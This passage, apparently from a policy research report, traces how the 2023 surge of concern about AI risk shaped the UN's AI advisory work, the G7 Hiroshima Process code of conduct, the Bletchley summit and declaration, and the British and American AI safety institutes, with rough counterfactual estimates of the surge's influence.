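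That report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), returned to the complaint of 2020 with better figures. It found 118 countries outside all seven of the AI initiatives it examined, a number that Chesterman rounds down to a hundred. It made seven recommendations:

- an independent scientific panel, with a yearly report on AI's capabilities and risks
- a policy dialogue between governments and others, twice a year
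- an exchange for technical standards
- a network for training officials and researchers
- a global fund for countries that lack computing power and skills
- a common framework for data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

The experts also discussed an international AI agency, which Guterres had supported in June 2023, but did not include it in their seven recommendations. On severe risk, they wrote that nobody understood AI systems well enough to control them fully, and proposed that the scientific panel issue special reports when new dangers emerged.

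Governments took up only part of this in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at the Summit. They agreed to set up the scientific panel and start a global dialogue on AI governance, both within the UN. For the fund, they only asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options", according to ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*. Chesterman, who had worked on the final report, recalls "no appetite and even less money" at the Summit for anything more ambitious. In August 2025, the General Assembly settled the terms of the panel and the dialogue and set the first dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva, where the panel, appointed earlier in 2026, was due to present its report.

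The step that most plausibly depended on the surge came in mid-2023, when Guterres turned a neglected proposal into a body with members and a deadline. The Compact depended on the surge much less, because by July 2022 preparations were well advanced and AI was already among the possible subjects.

The scientific panel lies somewhere in between. The idea was older than the surge, since Canada and France had wanted a similar panel in 2018. The advisory body added a detailed UN proposal, published just as governments were finishing a text that could include it. Without the surge, governments might well have agreed on a paragraph about AI regulation in 2024 and no panel. But the panel also needed the General Assembly's consent in 2025, and by then governments had two more years of experience with the technology and other reasons to want a panel.

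## An old forum with a new task: the G7 Hiroshima Process

Unlike the UN, which had a neglected proposal to revive, the G7 had no existing proposal in 2023 for what became the Hiroshima Process. But it had been discussing AI for seven years and had already scheduled a meeting of digital ministers.

### AI at the G7 before ChatGPT

The G7 began discussing AI in 2016, under Japan's previous presidency, and those talks helped prepare the way for the OECD's AI principles, as the digital ministers recalled in the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) of 30 April.

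The G7 continued to discuss AI under the two presidencies after Japan's. Under Italy in 2017, ministers meeting in Turin agreed to hold exchanges on "human-centric" AI. Under Canada in 2018, the leaders themselves issued the Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence, a short list of voluntary commitments on matters such as research, retraining workers and public trust. So the G7's leaders had dealt with AI before, but only in general terms and without asking anything specific of companies.

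AI then fell from near the top of the agenda. In May 2022, under Germany's presidency, the digital ministers discussed subjects including data, online safety and technical standards, according to *Results of G7 Digital Affairs Ministers Meeting* (2022) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. They adopted one text on data flows and another on protecting digital infrastructure from cyberattacks.

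### What Japan had planned for 2023

On 11 October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT's release, Japan set the next G7 digital ministers' meeting for 29 and 30 April 2023 in Takasaki (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting Schedule and Name*, 2022). An undated agenda from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has six items, with cross-border data flows first and "Responsible AI and Global AI Governance" fifth.

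Japan cared most about the first item. Since 2019 it had promoted "data free flow with trust", the idea that data should cross borders easily as long as countries protect privacy and security. In *April 30th Press Conference Reflection on the G7 Summit*, Japan's digital minister, Kono, called this the key policy of Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's government. The ministers agreed in Takasaki to set up a new body for it, so the surge did not displace Japan's main project.

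The best evidence of what Japan wanted from the AI item is CSIS's *Japan’s Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, published on 14 February 2023. Its author, Hiroki Habuka, divided the G7 into two camps. France, Germany, Italy and Canada were heading for general AI laws with penalties. Japan, the United Kingdom and, for the time being, the United States preferred voluntary guidance and rules for particular sectors. Habuka expected the G7 to discuss how the two camps could work together, and suggested three steps:

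- sharing reports of AI accidents and examples of good practice
- agreeing on common technical standards
- making national rules "interoperable", so that a safety certificate or impact assessment required in one country would also count in another

He thought it was too early to discuss the details of the third step. He did not mention ChatGPT, which had been released eleven weeks earlier.

In Takasaki the G7 (2023) ministers adopted an action plan on interoperability that closely resembles this programme. They promised a workshop on risk assessment, auditing and certification, more support for technical standards, and help for developing countries that wanted to apply the OECD's principles. The plan mentions generative AI in a single clause. It probably shows roughly what the G7 would have produced on AI in 2023 without the surge.

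### From Altman's visit to the communiqué

The work on generative AI took shape in about six weeks. On 10 April 2023 Sam Altman met Kishida in Tokyo and discussed the technology's merits and risks such as privacy and copyright infringement, according to Newshub's *OpenAI CEO considers opening office in Japan as its government eyes adoption* (2023). The visit probably did not put the subject on the G7's agenda, because the digital ministers were already expected to discuss the dangers of AI, according to a Kyodo News report of the same day in LatestLY's *ChatGPT developer willing to open office in Japan amid concern over use*.

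On 19 April Kishida said the leaders would discuss ChatGPT at their May summit in Hiroshima, and that "international rules need to be created". BusinessWorld's *Japan's Kishida says ChatGPT will be on G7 summit agenda* (2023) noted that European Union lawmakers had called the same week for a summit on controlling such systems.

ChatGPT then dominated the ministers' meeting, according to an article in the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, carried by Asia News Network (2023). But the main dispute was the older one between the two camps. Mid-April drafts had committed the G7 to consistent AI rules. European officials resisted, apparently because they feared Japan and the United States would use such a commitment to weaken the EU's planned law. The ministers dropped a phrase about evaluating AI models under common standards and, at Japan's initiative, settled on the word "interoperability".

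They agreed more easily on generative AI. They planned "future G7 discussions" that could cover governance, intellectual property including copyright, transparency, disinformation, and responsible use.

Kishida took the matter to the leaders' level over the next three weeks. *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima* (Sim, 2023) reports that an AI expert played Kishida a deepfake of his own voice on 9 May. On 11 May he attended the first meeting of a new AI Strategy Council, and on 15 May he told Japanese media that he wanted a "Hiroshima AI Process". The leaders agreed to it on 19 May and published their communiqué the next day.

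The G7 leaders' paragraph on generative AI largely repeats the ministers' own, with the same five topics in the same order, so the ministers had chosen the subject matter by 30 April and the leaders mainly added political rank. The leaders did want to take stock of the technology "immediately", where the ministers had written "in the near term". They also turned the planned discussions into a named process with a working group and an end-of-year deadline. The deadline is weak evidence of alarm, because Japan's presidency ended on 31 December anyway.

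### Could the pause letter have prompted it?

The pause letter of 22 March could have caused the launch of the Hiroshima Process, since it came four weeks before Kishida put ChatGPT on the summit agenda, but the extinction statement came too late to have done so.

Habuka's paper suggests that the G7's AI agenda was still ordinary in mid-February, and by 10 April journalists expected the ministers to discuss AI's dangers. In between, OpenAI released GPT-4, the pause letter appeared, and Italy, a G7 member, temporarily banned ChatGPT over its collection of personal data. Any of these could have changed the agenda, so the dates don't show whether the surge of attention to AI risk did.

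The list of topics is more informative. The letter's signatories had asked for a halt to training, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm, none of which is among the five topics. Disinformation and transparency overlap with the letter's concerns, but the ministers had other reasons to choose them. They were already working on foreign disinformation, partly because of Russia's war against Ukraine, and transparency was one of the OECD's principles. Copyright and privacy, which dominate the press reports from Tokyo and Takasaki, are problems that people noticed when they used chatbots and image generators or found their own work in the training data.

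Other evidence fits this reading. In Takasaki, the European Commission's Margrethe Vestager explained the urgency by saying, "Now everyone has AI at their fingertips." Habuka returned to the subject in June in CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, this time linking the importance of the G7's talks to the launch of models such as GPT-4. The official explanation, given in *Hiroshima AI Process* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, is the "rapid development and spread of generative AI". The ministers' list of topics, which predates the launch of the Hiroshima Process, also supports this reading.

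The Japanese government's support for ChatGPT also makes the pause letter an unlikely cause. According to Sim, at least six cabinet ministers had publicly promoted the chatbot as a way to raise productivity. One government source compared Japan to a tortoise overtaking hares that had stopped to rest because of regulation. A government with these views had good reason to want international rules, since it could help keep them light, but it was not trying to stop anyone from training larger models.

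The letter might still have influenced Kishida indirectly. If it prompted the European lawmakers to call for a summit, it added to the pressure on him in the week of his announcement. But Altman's visit, the Italian ban and the need for an agenda for his own summit also gave him reasons to act, so the process would probably have started in the same month without the letter. The capability shock mattered far more to the launch than the risk warnings did.

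### From five topics to eleven actions

The concerns in the G7's texts changed over the next five months. The table compares the leaders' communiqué of May with the ten draft principles in the G7 (2023) ministers' statement of 7 September and with the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* of 30 October. The Guiding Principles published with the code are the same eleven points without most of the detail.

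| Subject | 20 May 2023 | 7 September 2023 | 30 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Second of five topics | For further consideration; not in the ten draft principles | Part of the last of eleven actions |
| Disinformation | One of five topics | A main concern in the OECD's report; research projects on detecting it | An example of a threat to democratic values |
| Marking AI-generated content | No mention | Seventh draft principle | Seventh action |
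| Protecting models from theft | No mention | "Cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" | Adds secure storage of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No mention | No mention | First danger that developers should test for |
| Help with cyberattacks | No mention | No mention | Second danger that developers should test for |
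| Models that copy themselves or train other models | No mention | No mention | Also among the dangers to test for |
| Human extinction | No mention | No mention | No mention |

The code does not use the phrase "loss of control". Its closest references are to the danger of models copying themselves and to their capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure. It also lists events that could set off a chain reaction affecting "an entire city" among the risks for developers to consider.

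Copyright, by contrast, became less prominent. It was one of the main worries in April and May, but by October the G7 merely encouraged developers to adopt "appropriate safeguards" for it.

The table does not establish that governments became alarmed about weapons in September and October, because the September statement gave only the headings of the draft principles. The eleven headings in the October text do not mention weapons either, and the severe risks appear in the explanation under the first action. Negotiators may already have had that explanation in September and left it out of a short public statement.

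### Where the severe risks came from

The most likely source of the G7's draft principles is a set of eight voluntary commitments that seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made to the White House on 21 July 2023. The companies promised, for example, to have their models tested before release, to report what the models could and could not do, and to protect the model weights. Each of the eight commitments has a counterpart among the ten draft principles that the G7 ministers published seven weeks later. The other two principles concern risk management plans and technical standards.

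The October list of dangers follows the American one just as closely. Both start with weapons and cyberattacks, then cover systems that use tools or control physical equipment and models that copy themselves, and then social harms such as bias. Both add that a model's hacking skills can also be useful for defence. The G7's code refers to "organizations making these commitments", which suits a promise signed by companies better than a code that governments wrote for them.

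Independent drafting could hardly have produced so much shared wording, so the overlap is close to a smoking-gun test. It shows that G7 negotiators used the White House text, though not which government proposed it. They also extended the American list, adding nuclear risks, interference with critical infrastructure, models that train other models, threats to democratic values and the chain reaction.

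A report that the OECD compiled in July and August 2023 on G7 members' priorities for generative AI helps show how much difference the borrowing made. The main concerns were transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. Except for security and safety, which is too general to reveal much, these were the same concerns as in April and May. The governments' stated priorities had apparently changed little since the extinction statement, and without the American text the code would probably have focused on them.

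The risk warnings therefore influenced the code more than the launch, although indirectly. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the extinction statement seven weeks before the White House commitments, and the American government was looking for a quick response to public concern. The surge of attention gave governments a reason to adopt the companies' list of dangers, but the companies did not need the open letters to think of them. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had outside researchers test whether the model could copy itself.

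In an article by the Government of Japan, Yutaka Matsuo, the chairman of Japan's AI Strategy Council, called it "a great achievement" that the result included some specific points when so many parties had to accept the text. The article's instances of such points are the examples of risks and the technology for identifying AI-generated content, both of which were already in the White House commitments.

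### Existence, timing and content

The process fits the "newly launched" category, and its existence depended heavily on the surge. Without the surge, the G7 would almost certainly still have adopted its action plan on interoperability, but the chance that its leaders would have ordered a dedicated AI process with its own working group was perhaps 10% by the end of 2023. Nothing in the record before ChatGPT points to such a process, and the European members were reluctant even to discuss common rules in the near future. The chance might have risen to 35% by the end of 2026, because the EU's law would have made differences between national rules more costly for companies, and AI systems would have kept improving.

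If the chance with the surge was 90% in both cases, the formula for the probability of necessity gives the surge about 89% of the credit for the process existing by the end of 2023, and about 61% for it existing by the end of 2026. Both figures are rough guesses, especially the second. If the chance of the process existing by the end of 2023 without the surge were 20% instead of 10%, the first figure would fall only to about 78%.

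The surge probably also made the work faster. The code appeared just over five months after the leaders' instruction, whereas the OECD took a year from deciding to write principles to adopting them. The surge may explain part of the difference, but the G7 is also a small group, and its working group could rely on the OECD's staff and borrowed much of the code's text.

The order in which the G7 did the work is better evidence of urgency. In September the ministers called a code for developers of advanced systems "one of the most urgent priorities for global society". On 9 October Kishida told an internet governance conference in Kyoto that the G7 was preparing this code for an online summit that autumn. Principles for everyone else who builds or uses AI would follow by the end of the year (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Internet Governance Forum 2023*, 2023). The G7 would have had less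 reason to put the makers of the most capable models first in an ordinary exercise. But the Bletchley summit gave the G7 another reason to hurry, so not all of the speed reflects alarm within the G7.

The code's content also has older elements. It builds explicitly on the OECD's principles, and the governments added that different jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to applying it. That wording protects the EU's law from the common rules that European officials had opposed in April. The surge explains the code's focus on advanced models and, through US influence, on severe risks. But the code is voluntary because the G7 cannot issue binding ones, not because of the surge.

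### The reporting framework and the later presidencies

The code included no way to check whether companies followed it. The G7 leaders promised in October 2023 to develop one, and in March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the ministers gave the task to the OECD. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a questionnaire that summer. The reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group. Organisations describe how they carry out the code's eleven actions, and the OECD publishes their answers.

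Seventeen organisations published the first reports on 22 April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Amazon or Meta, which had also made the White House commitments. Seven of the seventeen were Japanese companies, and one was a preparatory school. By 4 May 2026 the total had reached only 25. By then the OECD was testing a shorter version of the framework, which suggests it considered the original too burdensome.

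Governments have joined in greater numbers, perhaps because joining commits them to little. Japan started a "Friends Group" in May 2024 for countries that support the process, and it had 66 members by March 2026. CAIDP has welcomed the companies' reports. But it told the G7 in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not protect human rights and that governments should turn the principles into law.

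The G7's interest has moved towards the use of AI. At Kananaskis in June 2025, under Canada's presidency, the leaders launched a plan to help businesses adopt the technology, and presented the Hiroshima Process as a way to build the trust this would require. That December the ministers asked the OECD to make the companies' reports easier to understand. CAIDP counts France, which took over the presidency in 2026, among the presidencies that have reaffirmed and extended the process, but doesn't name a French text that does so. The French presidency's main statement on the subject is the declaration digital ministers adopted in Paris on 29 May 2026. Secure AI and the adoption of AI are two of its four priorities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G7 digital and technology ministers adopted ministerial declaration on digital and technology* (2026).

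## Newly launched: the Bletchley summit and declaration

Britain took part in the Hiroshima Process as a G7 member, but within three weeks of the leaders' agreement in Hiroshima, it announced its own AI summit. Unlike the G7 process, the summit was not part of an existing forum, so it depended much more on one government's decision, and in practice on its prime minister, Rishi Sunak.

### British policy in March 2023

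On 29 March 2023 the UK Government published a white paper proposing how to regulate AI. The government had set out the same approach in July 2022 and finished collecting comments on it that September, before ChatGPT's release. The white paper is therefore a fairly good guide to what British policy would have been without the surge of attention to AI risk.

The government planned to leave AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection. It thought it was "premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT) because this might stifle innovation. It gave examples of its international work on AI at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the G7, the Council of Europe and elsewhere, but gave no hint of a summit. Slaughter and May's *UK’s plans for AI Regulation* noted that the white paper came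 out on the day the pause letter made the news, so the letter cannot have influenced it.

Some ideas behind the summit were already in the white paper, though. The government wanted a central team to monitor unlikely but very serious dangers, including "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks. It also mentioned research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and hoped to "lead the global conversation" on foundation models. British officials evidently did not need the open letters of 2023 to learn about extreme risks. But those risks became a higher priority, going from one item for a future risk register in March to a reason to bring governments together by June.

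A new government team, the Foundation Model Taskforce, was clearly redirected in the same way. In the white paper, its purpose was to build British expertise and harness the technology's benefits. Less than three months later, in June, the investor Ian Hogarth became its chairman, and the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* put "vital AI safety research" first, though it still mentioned the opportunities.

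### The House of Lords proposal of 2018

In April 2018, a House of Lords committee proposed a London summit on AI ethics. It wanted governments, companies, academics and civil society to take part "on as equal a footing as possible" and develop a common framework. The committee does not seem to have given the idea much prominence. UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), the notice announcing the committee's report, lists many of its recommendations but not the summit.

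The UK Government replied in June 2018. It quoted the committee's recommendation for a summit in full, then described its new AI offices and a support package of up to £950 million for the industry. It neither accepted nor rejected the proposal, and no summit was held by the committee's deadline, the end of 2019.

"Newly launched" fits Bletchley better than "proposed earlier", even though the Lords had recommended a British AI summit before ChatGPT. To count as "proposed earlier", the proposal and the later event must be the same initiative. The UN advisory body qualifies because Guterres had announced it himself and his office reused the text of the old plan three years later. The British government never adopted the Lords' proposal, and the summit it eventually held had a different purpose and a narrower guest list. Ritchie and colleagues, who present Bletchley as the delayed result of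 the 2018 proposal, would need evidence that someone in Downing Street took the idea from it.

The proposal still helps in estimating what would have happened without the surge. It shows that British politicians had thought of hosting a global summit on AI years before, but that the government's wish to lead on AI, expressed in its 2018 reply and again in the white paper, had not been enough to produce one in five years.

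### From 24 May to 7 June

In mid-April 2023, a group of European Union lawmakers asked the European Commission and the United States to convene a summit on AI. The group included Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act. They called some of the pause letter's statements alarmist but agreed with its main message that powerful AI needed political attention. Their appeal links the letter to the idea of a summit, but not to Sunak's decision to hold one.

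On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a statement issued that day, they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Sunak described AI safety as an increasingly international task, "as agreed at the G7", and said Britain was well placed to lead the discussion. The statement does not mention a summit.

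On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, which all three executives had signed. On 7 June the government announced that it would host the first major global summit on AI safety. SheCanCode's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* reprinted the press release, which mentions a warning that leading experts had issued "last week". Sunak discussed AI with President Biden in Washington on 8 June. Britain had not yet given a date for the summit, according to a Reuters report in Inquirer Technology's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023).

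This order of events suggests that the extinction statement helped to cause the summit, but a later account complicates this. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two people with knowledge of the Downing Street meeting. They said that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from economic opportunities to risks, and asked why they had signed a "declaration" that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. TIME adds that he invited them to the summit, which Britain was "planning to host that November". The description of the declaration fits the extinction statement, which came out six days after the meeting.

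A simple mistake about the date of the meeting is unlikely. TIME places it in May and about three weeks before a speech that Sunak gave on 12 June, which fits 24 May. Three other explanations are possible:

| Explanation | Evidence | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| The executives had already signed, and Sunak knew | The center must have collected signatures before publishing them | The statement could have influenced Sunak in private, before the public had seen it |
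| The sources combined the meeting with a later conversation | They were recalling events from about 20 months earlier | Sunak was asking about extreme risks before the statement, which could have influenced him only after 30 May |
| The sources confused the statement with the pause letter | Weak: the three executives had not signed that letter, and it did not compare AI to nuclear war | The March letter would deserve some of the credit |

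The first explanation is the most likely. Campaigners often show a statement to well-connected people before releasing it, and a prime minister about to meet three signatories could easily have heard of it. This explanation also doesn't require TIME's sources to be wrong. The second is still possible, because people often merge related conversations in memory.

TIME claims that a summit was already planned by 24 May. Its reference to November probably reflects what happened later, because the government was still giving no date on 8 June. But Sunak could have told his visitors that he hoped to hold a summit that year. The government's silence about a summit on 24 May is weak evidence that none was planned, since governments rarely reveal such plans before they have consulted their allies.

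If Sunak had already decided by 24 May, the publication of the statement and the reaction to it cannot have caused the decision. The press release's reference to "last week" would then only have helped to present an existing plan. If he decided between 30 May and 7 June, the statement may have persuaded him. The earlier date seems more likely, because eight days is very little time to conceive a global summit and prepare to discuss it with an American president. Invitations or briefing papers from May would settle the question.

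Sunak discussed existential threats with the heads of the AI labs before the extinction statement came out, so he may have heard the warnings about risk mostly in person, from the people whose systems had caused the alarm.

### What Sunak and his representatives said

A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* and said that when so many of the biggest developers warned of such risks, leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". He then described three actions, the second of which included the summit.

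He gave this speech to promote a summit he had already arranged, so it should be discounted somewhat. But he had made the same argument on 12 June, when he told a technology conference that AI's "very pioneers" were warning about its dangers, according to TIME. The argument was also slightly awkward for a politician who described himself as an optimist about technology. He had to add that nobody should lose sleep over extinction and that some experts thought it would never happen. If the government had only wanted a respectable theme, it could have chosen an easier one.

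Matt Clifford, a technology investor who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, gave MPs a different explanation on 8 November (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). He said that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that he expected models in 2024 to receive 10 to 100 times that investment. He said that more investment made models more capable, but that even their creators could not predict which abilities a new model would have. According to Clifford, Sunak had decided "in the summer" that governments should act before those models arrived.

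Clifford did not mention either open letter, and his account fits the capability shock much better than the risk warnings. But he told the MPs he had joined the department only ten weeks earlier, well after the summit's announcement, so he may not have witnessed the decision. He was also explaining the summit to MPs who worried that the government was neglecting present-day harms such as bias, so he had a reason to avoid talking about extinction.

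The two explanations can both be right. Sunak seems to have taken the warnings seriously because they came from people who built the systems and because the systems were visibly improving fast. The sudden jump in AI capabilities explains why the government wanted to act in 2023, while the warnings better explain why it focused on catastrophic risk.

Joe White, the British technology envoy to the United States, gave a more practical reason for focusing on existential risk, which was that it avoided duplicating the G7's work. This is plausible, because the G7 had already taken up disinformation, copyright and transparency. Emran Mian, a senior official who gave evidence with Clifford, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the same officials and ministers had worked on both the G7 process and the summit, so they would have known which subjects the G7 had not taken up. But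 White's explanation requires that existential risk was already respectable enough for governments to discuss, and the warnings had helped to make it so.

### Standing, votes and investment

Sunak also had reasons for holding a summit that had little to do with AI risk. Britain had left the European Union in 2020 and had no vote on the AI Act. A summit would show that it could still influence the rules for AI. NCC Group's *UK pitched as hub for AI regulation* (2023) reported that Sunak used his visit to Washington to present Britain as a global hub for AI regulation, and that someone asked him whether the country was too small for that role.

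Sunak also wanted investment. Two days after meeting the laboratory heads, he discussed "opportunities for growth in the industry" with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023). The announcement of the summit also advertised companies that were expanding their AI work in Britain. In his October speech, Sunak said that leading on safe AI would attract "new jobs and investment" and praised British taxes and visas.

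The third possible motive is electoral. Sunak had to call a general election by January 2025, and hosting world leaders might have made him look like a statesman. This is the weakest of the three explanations because it would apply equally to a summit on almost any popular subject, and AI safety was not an obvious way to win votes.

The desire for standing and investment probably mattered a good deal. It helps explain why Britain was the host, and perhaps why the government preferred a summit to a law that might have annoyed the companies. But these motives were permanent, so they do not explain the change between March and June 2023. They would also more naturally have led to a summit about innovation. Clifford told the MPs that people often asked him why the government did not emphasise innovation instead, and that he answered that only safe AI would be adopted.

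The summit therefore probably required both the surge and the wish for prestige. The wish for prestige had produced no summit in the years before ChatGPT. The surge affected every large government, but most of them did not call a summit.

Without the surge, the chance of a British-hosted global summit on AI safety by the end of 2023 was perhaps 2%. With the surge it was perhaps 40%, since Sunak could easily have left the subject to the G7 or another host. By the formula for the probability of necessity, the surge then gets about 95% of the credit, or about 88% if the chance without it was 5%. By the end of 2026, when AI systems would have improved a great deal anyway, the chance of such a summit might have been 15% without the surge and 50% with it, which would give the surge 70% of the credit.

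The separate effect of the risk warnings is harder to assess. With the capability shock but no warnings, the chance of a British AI summit of some kind in 2023 might have been 20%, half the chance with both the shock and the warnings. But that summit would probably have dealt with the use and misuse of chatbots, much as the G7 did at first.

### What the declaration says about catastrophe

The governments at Bletchley Park agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) on the first day, 1 November. Its most quoted sentence refers to the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the most capable models. The sentence before it names cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as special concerns.

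The signatories also referred to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This is the vocabulary of researchers who study how AI might escape human control, and it is hard to imagine the G7 or the OECD using it in 2019. The phrase is good evidence that the ideas behind the risk warnings influenced the text, but weaker evidence that the open letters themselves did, because the British white paper had already mentioned alignment in March.

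The declaration is still much milder than the extinction statement. It doesn't mention extinction or existential risk, or compare AI to pandemics or nuclear war. Its word "catastrophic" could describe a large cyberattack as well as the end of humanity. The governments began with AI's benefits, then stressed fairness, privacy, human rights and the need to reduce bias before turning to the most capable models. They also recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, a phrase close to the title of the British white paper.

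Clifford's evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee helps explain this breadth. He said the definition of frontier AI had been contentious before the talks. Governments also still disagreed about whether "safety" included bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects. A text that covered these harms as well as catastrophic risks was easier for everyone to accept. The surge of attention may have put catastrophic risks on the agenda, but negotiations between governments determined how much of the text covered them.

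Many reports, including *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023), describe the parties as 28 countries and the European Union. The declaration confirms this, listing 29 names, one of which is the European Union. The names appear under a heading for the countries "represented", and the governments agreed to the text as a political statement, not a treaty. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, which brought the total to 29 countries and the European Union.

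The list includes China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), so it is much wider than the G7. Sunak had defended inviting China by arguing that a serious strategy had to try to include all the leading AI powers. That argument is strongest for dangers that cross borders, so the focus on catastrophic risk may have made Chinese participation easier to justify to British critics.

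### What Britain had wanted

The British government's stated aims changed between June and October:

| Aim | When stated | Result at Bletchley |
|---|---|---|
| Agree measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks | Announcement in June | None in the declaration; a smaller group agreed to cooperate on testing |
| Agree the first international statement on the nature of the risks | Sunak's speech in October | The declaration |
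| Set up a global expert panel to report on the science | Sunak's speech in October | The countries agreed to support a report, with Yoshua Bengio as chairman |
| Put AI safety on the international agenda | Clifford's recollection in November of the aim that summer | Achieved, with two more summits agreed |

The most ambitious aim was the one set in June, in the UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, and the declaration did not meet it. The parties promised to build a shared understanding of the risks and to develop their "respective" policies, which left each government free to do as it liked. Clifford said that in the summer his side would probably have been satisfied with getting safety onto the agenda, but he said this after the event, when such a modest expectation made the results look better.

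The agreement on testing came closest to the original aim. On the second day, ten countries and the European Union met the leading AI companies without China. According to Clifford, the companies agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. He said there had been no disagreement, and that China was absent because Chinese and Western companies operate in separate markets and because of a lack of security cooperation. The commitment was voluntary, and he admitted that the companies could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow".

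### The safety report

The idea of a scientific report was older than the surge. Both Sunak and Clifford compared it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Canada and France had also used as a model in 2018. The 2023 plan differed in its speed. Clifford said the British government worried that the UN's new advisory body would take too long, and wanted a report within six months, before the next generation of AI models.

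The choice of Bengio to lead the official scientific report connects it more directly to the risk warnings. He was a prominent author of those warnings and had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement only months earlier. Mian told the MPs that officials had got to know Bengio through the advisory board that Hogarth set up for the taskforce.

Bengio's group has continued to publish the report agreed at Bletchley, with an interim version in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. Of everything agreed at the summit, the report has stayed closest to its original subject.

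### The safety institutes

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It grew out of the Downing Street meeting, where, according to TIME, Sunak persuaded all three executives to let the government examine their latest models before release. The details took much longer to work out. British officials first asked for the model weights, but the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. The officials dropped the request when they realised they could do most of their tests through an ordinary chat interface.

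By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch. It had £100 million in public funding, about ten times the budget of the counterpart the United States created at the same time. TIME also noted that the institute often kept its results secret and had not shown that its tests made AI systems safer.

The British institute was mostly a result of the surge in attention to AI risk. The government had planned the taskforce before the open letters, but without them it would probably have remained a project for building British expertise. The American institute is a less certain case, because the White House was preparing its executive order on AI at the same time and might have created a testing body without Bletchley.

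Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and concentrated on crime and national security, leaving out bias and free speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Both continued testing under their new names, which suggests that the work no longer depended on the public mood of 2023.

### The later summits

Clifford told the MPs that South Korea and France had agreed to host the next two meetings as AI safety summits, but both meetings had broader agendas. In May 2024 the Seoul summit gave innovation and inclusion as much prominence as safety, although sixteen companies promised at the summit to publish plans for managing severe risks. The French called their meeting, in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit, and most of its programme concerned investment, public benefits and the environment. The American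 vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, which Britain complained did not deal adequately with national security.

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, calling it the AI Impact Summit and emphasising development and wider access to the technology. The focus on catastrophic risk had lasted for one full summit and part of a second. New hosts and a new American administration explain some of the change. But if governments had been moving towards a summit on extreme risk for their own reasons, they would probably have kept to the subject for longer, so the quick change suggests that Bletchley's theme depended heavily on the alarm of 2023 and on Sunak's interest in it.

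The summit series continued after its subject changed. In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that the government was working on "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI through the summits, the G7, the United Nations and partnerships with other countries' AI security institutes.

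## The arguments for and against crediting the surge

Britain would probably not have held its summit in 2023 without the surge, while the OECD's principles and the Council of Europe's treaty owed little to it. For the wave as a whole, people who play down the surge can say that governments were already launching AI initiatives almost every year. People who credit it can point out that the launches came soon after ChatGPT and that leaders mentioned it. Critics of the extinction warnings can accept that the surge had a large effect but argue that some of that effect was harmful.

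### Continuity: more initiatives were coming anyway

The argument from continuity has three premises:

1. Governments launched new international AI initiatives in nearly every year before 2023.
2. Whatever led them to do so was still at work in 2023.
3. The initiatives of 2023 were of the same kind as the earlier ones.

If all three are true, 2023 would have brought much the same initiatives without the surge.

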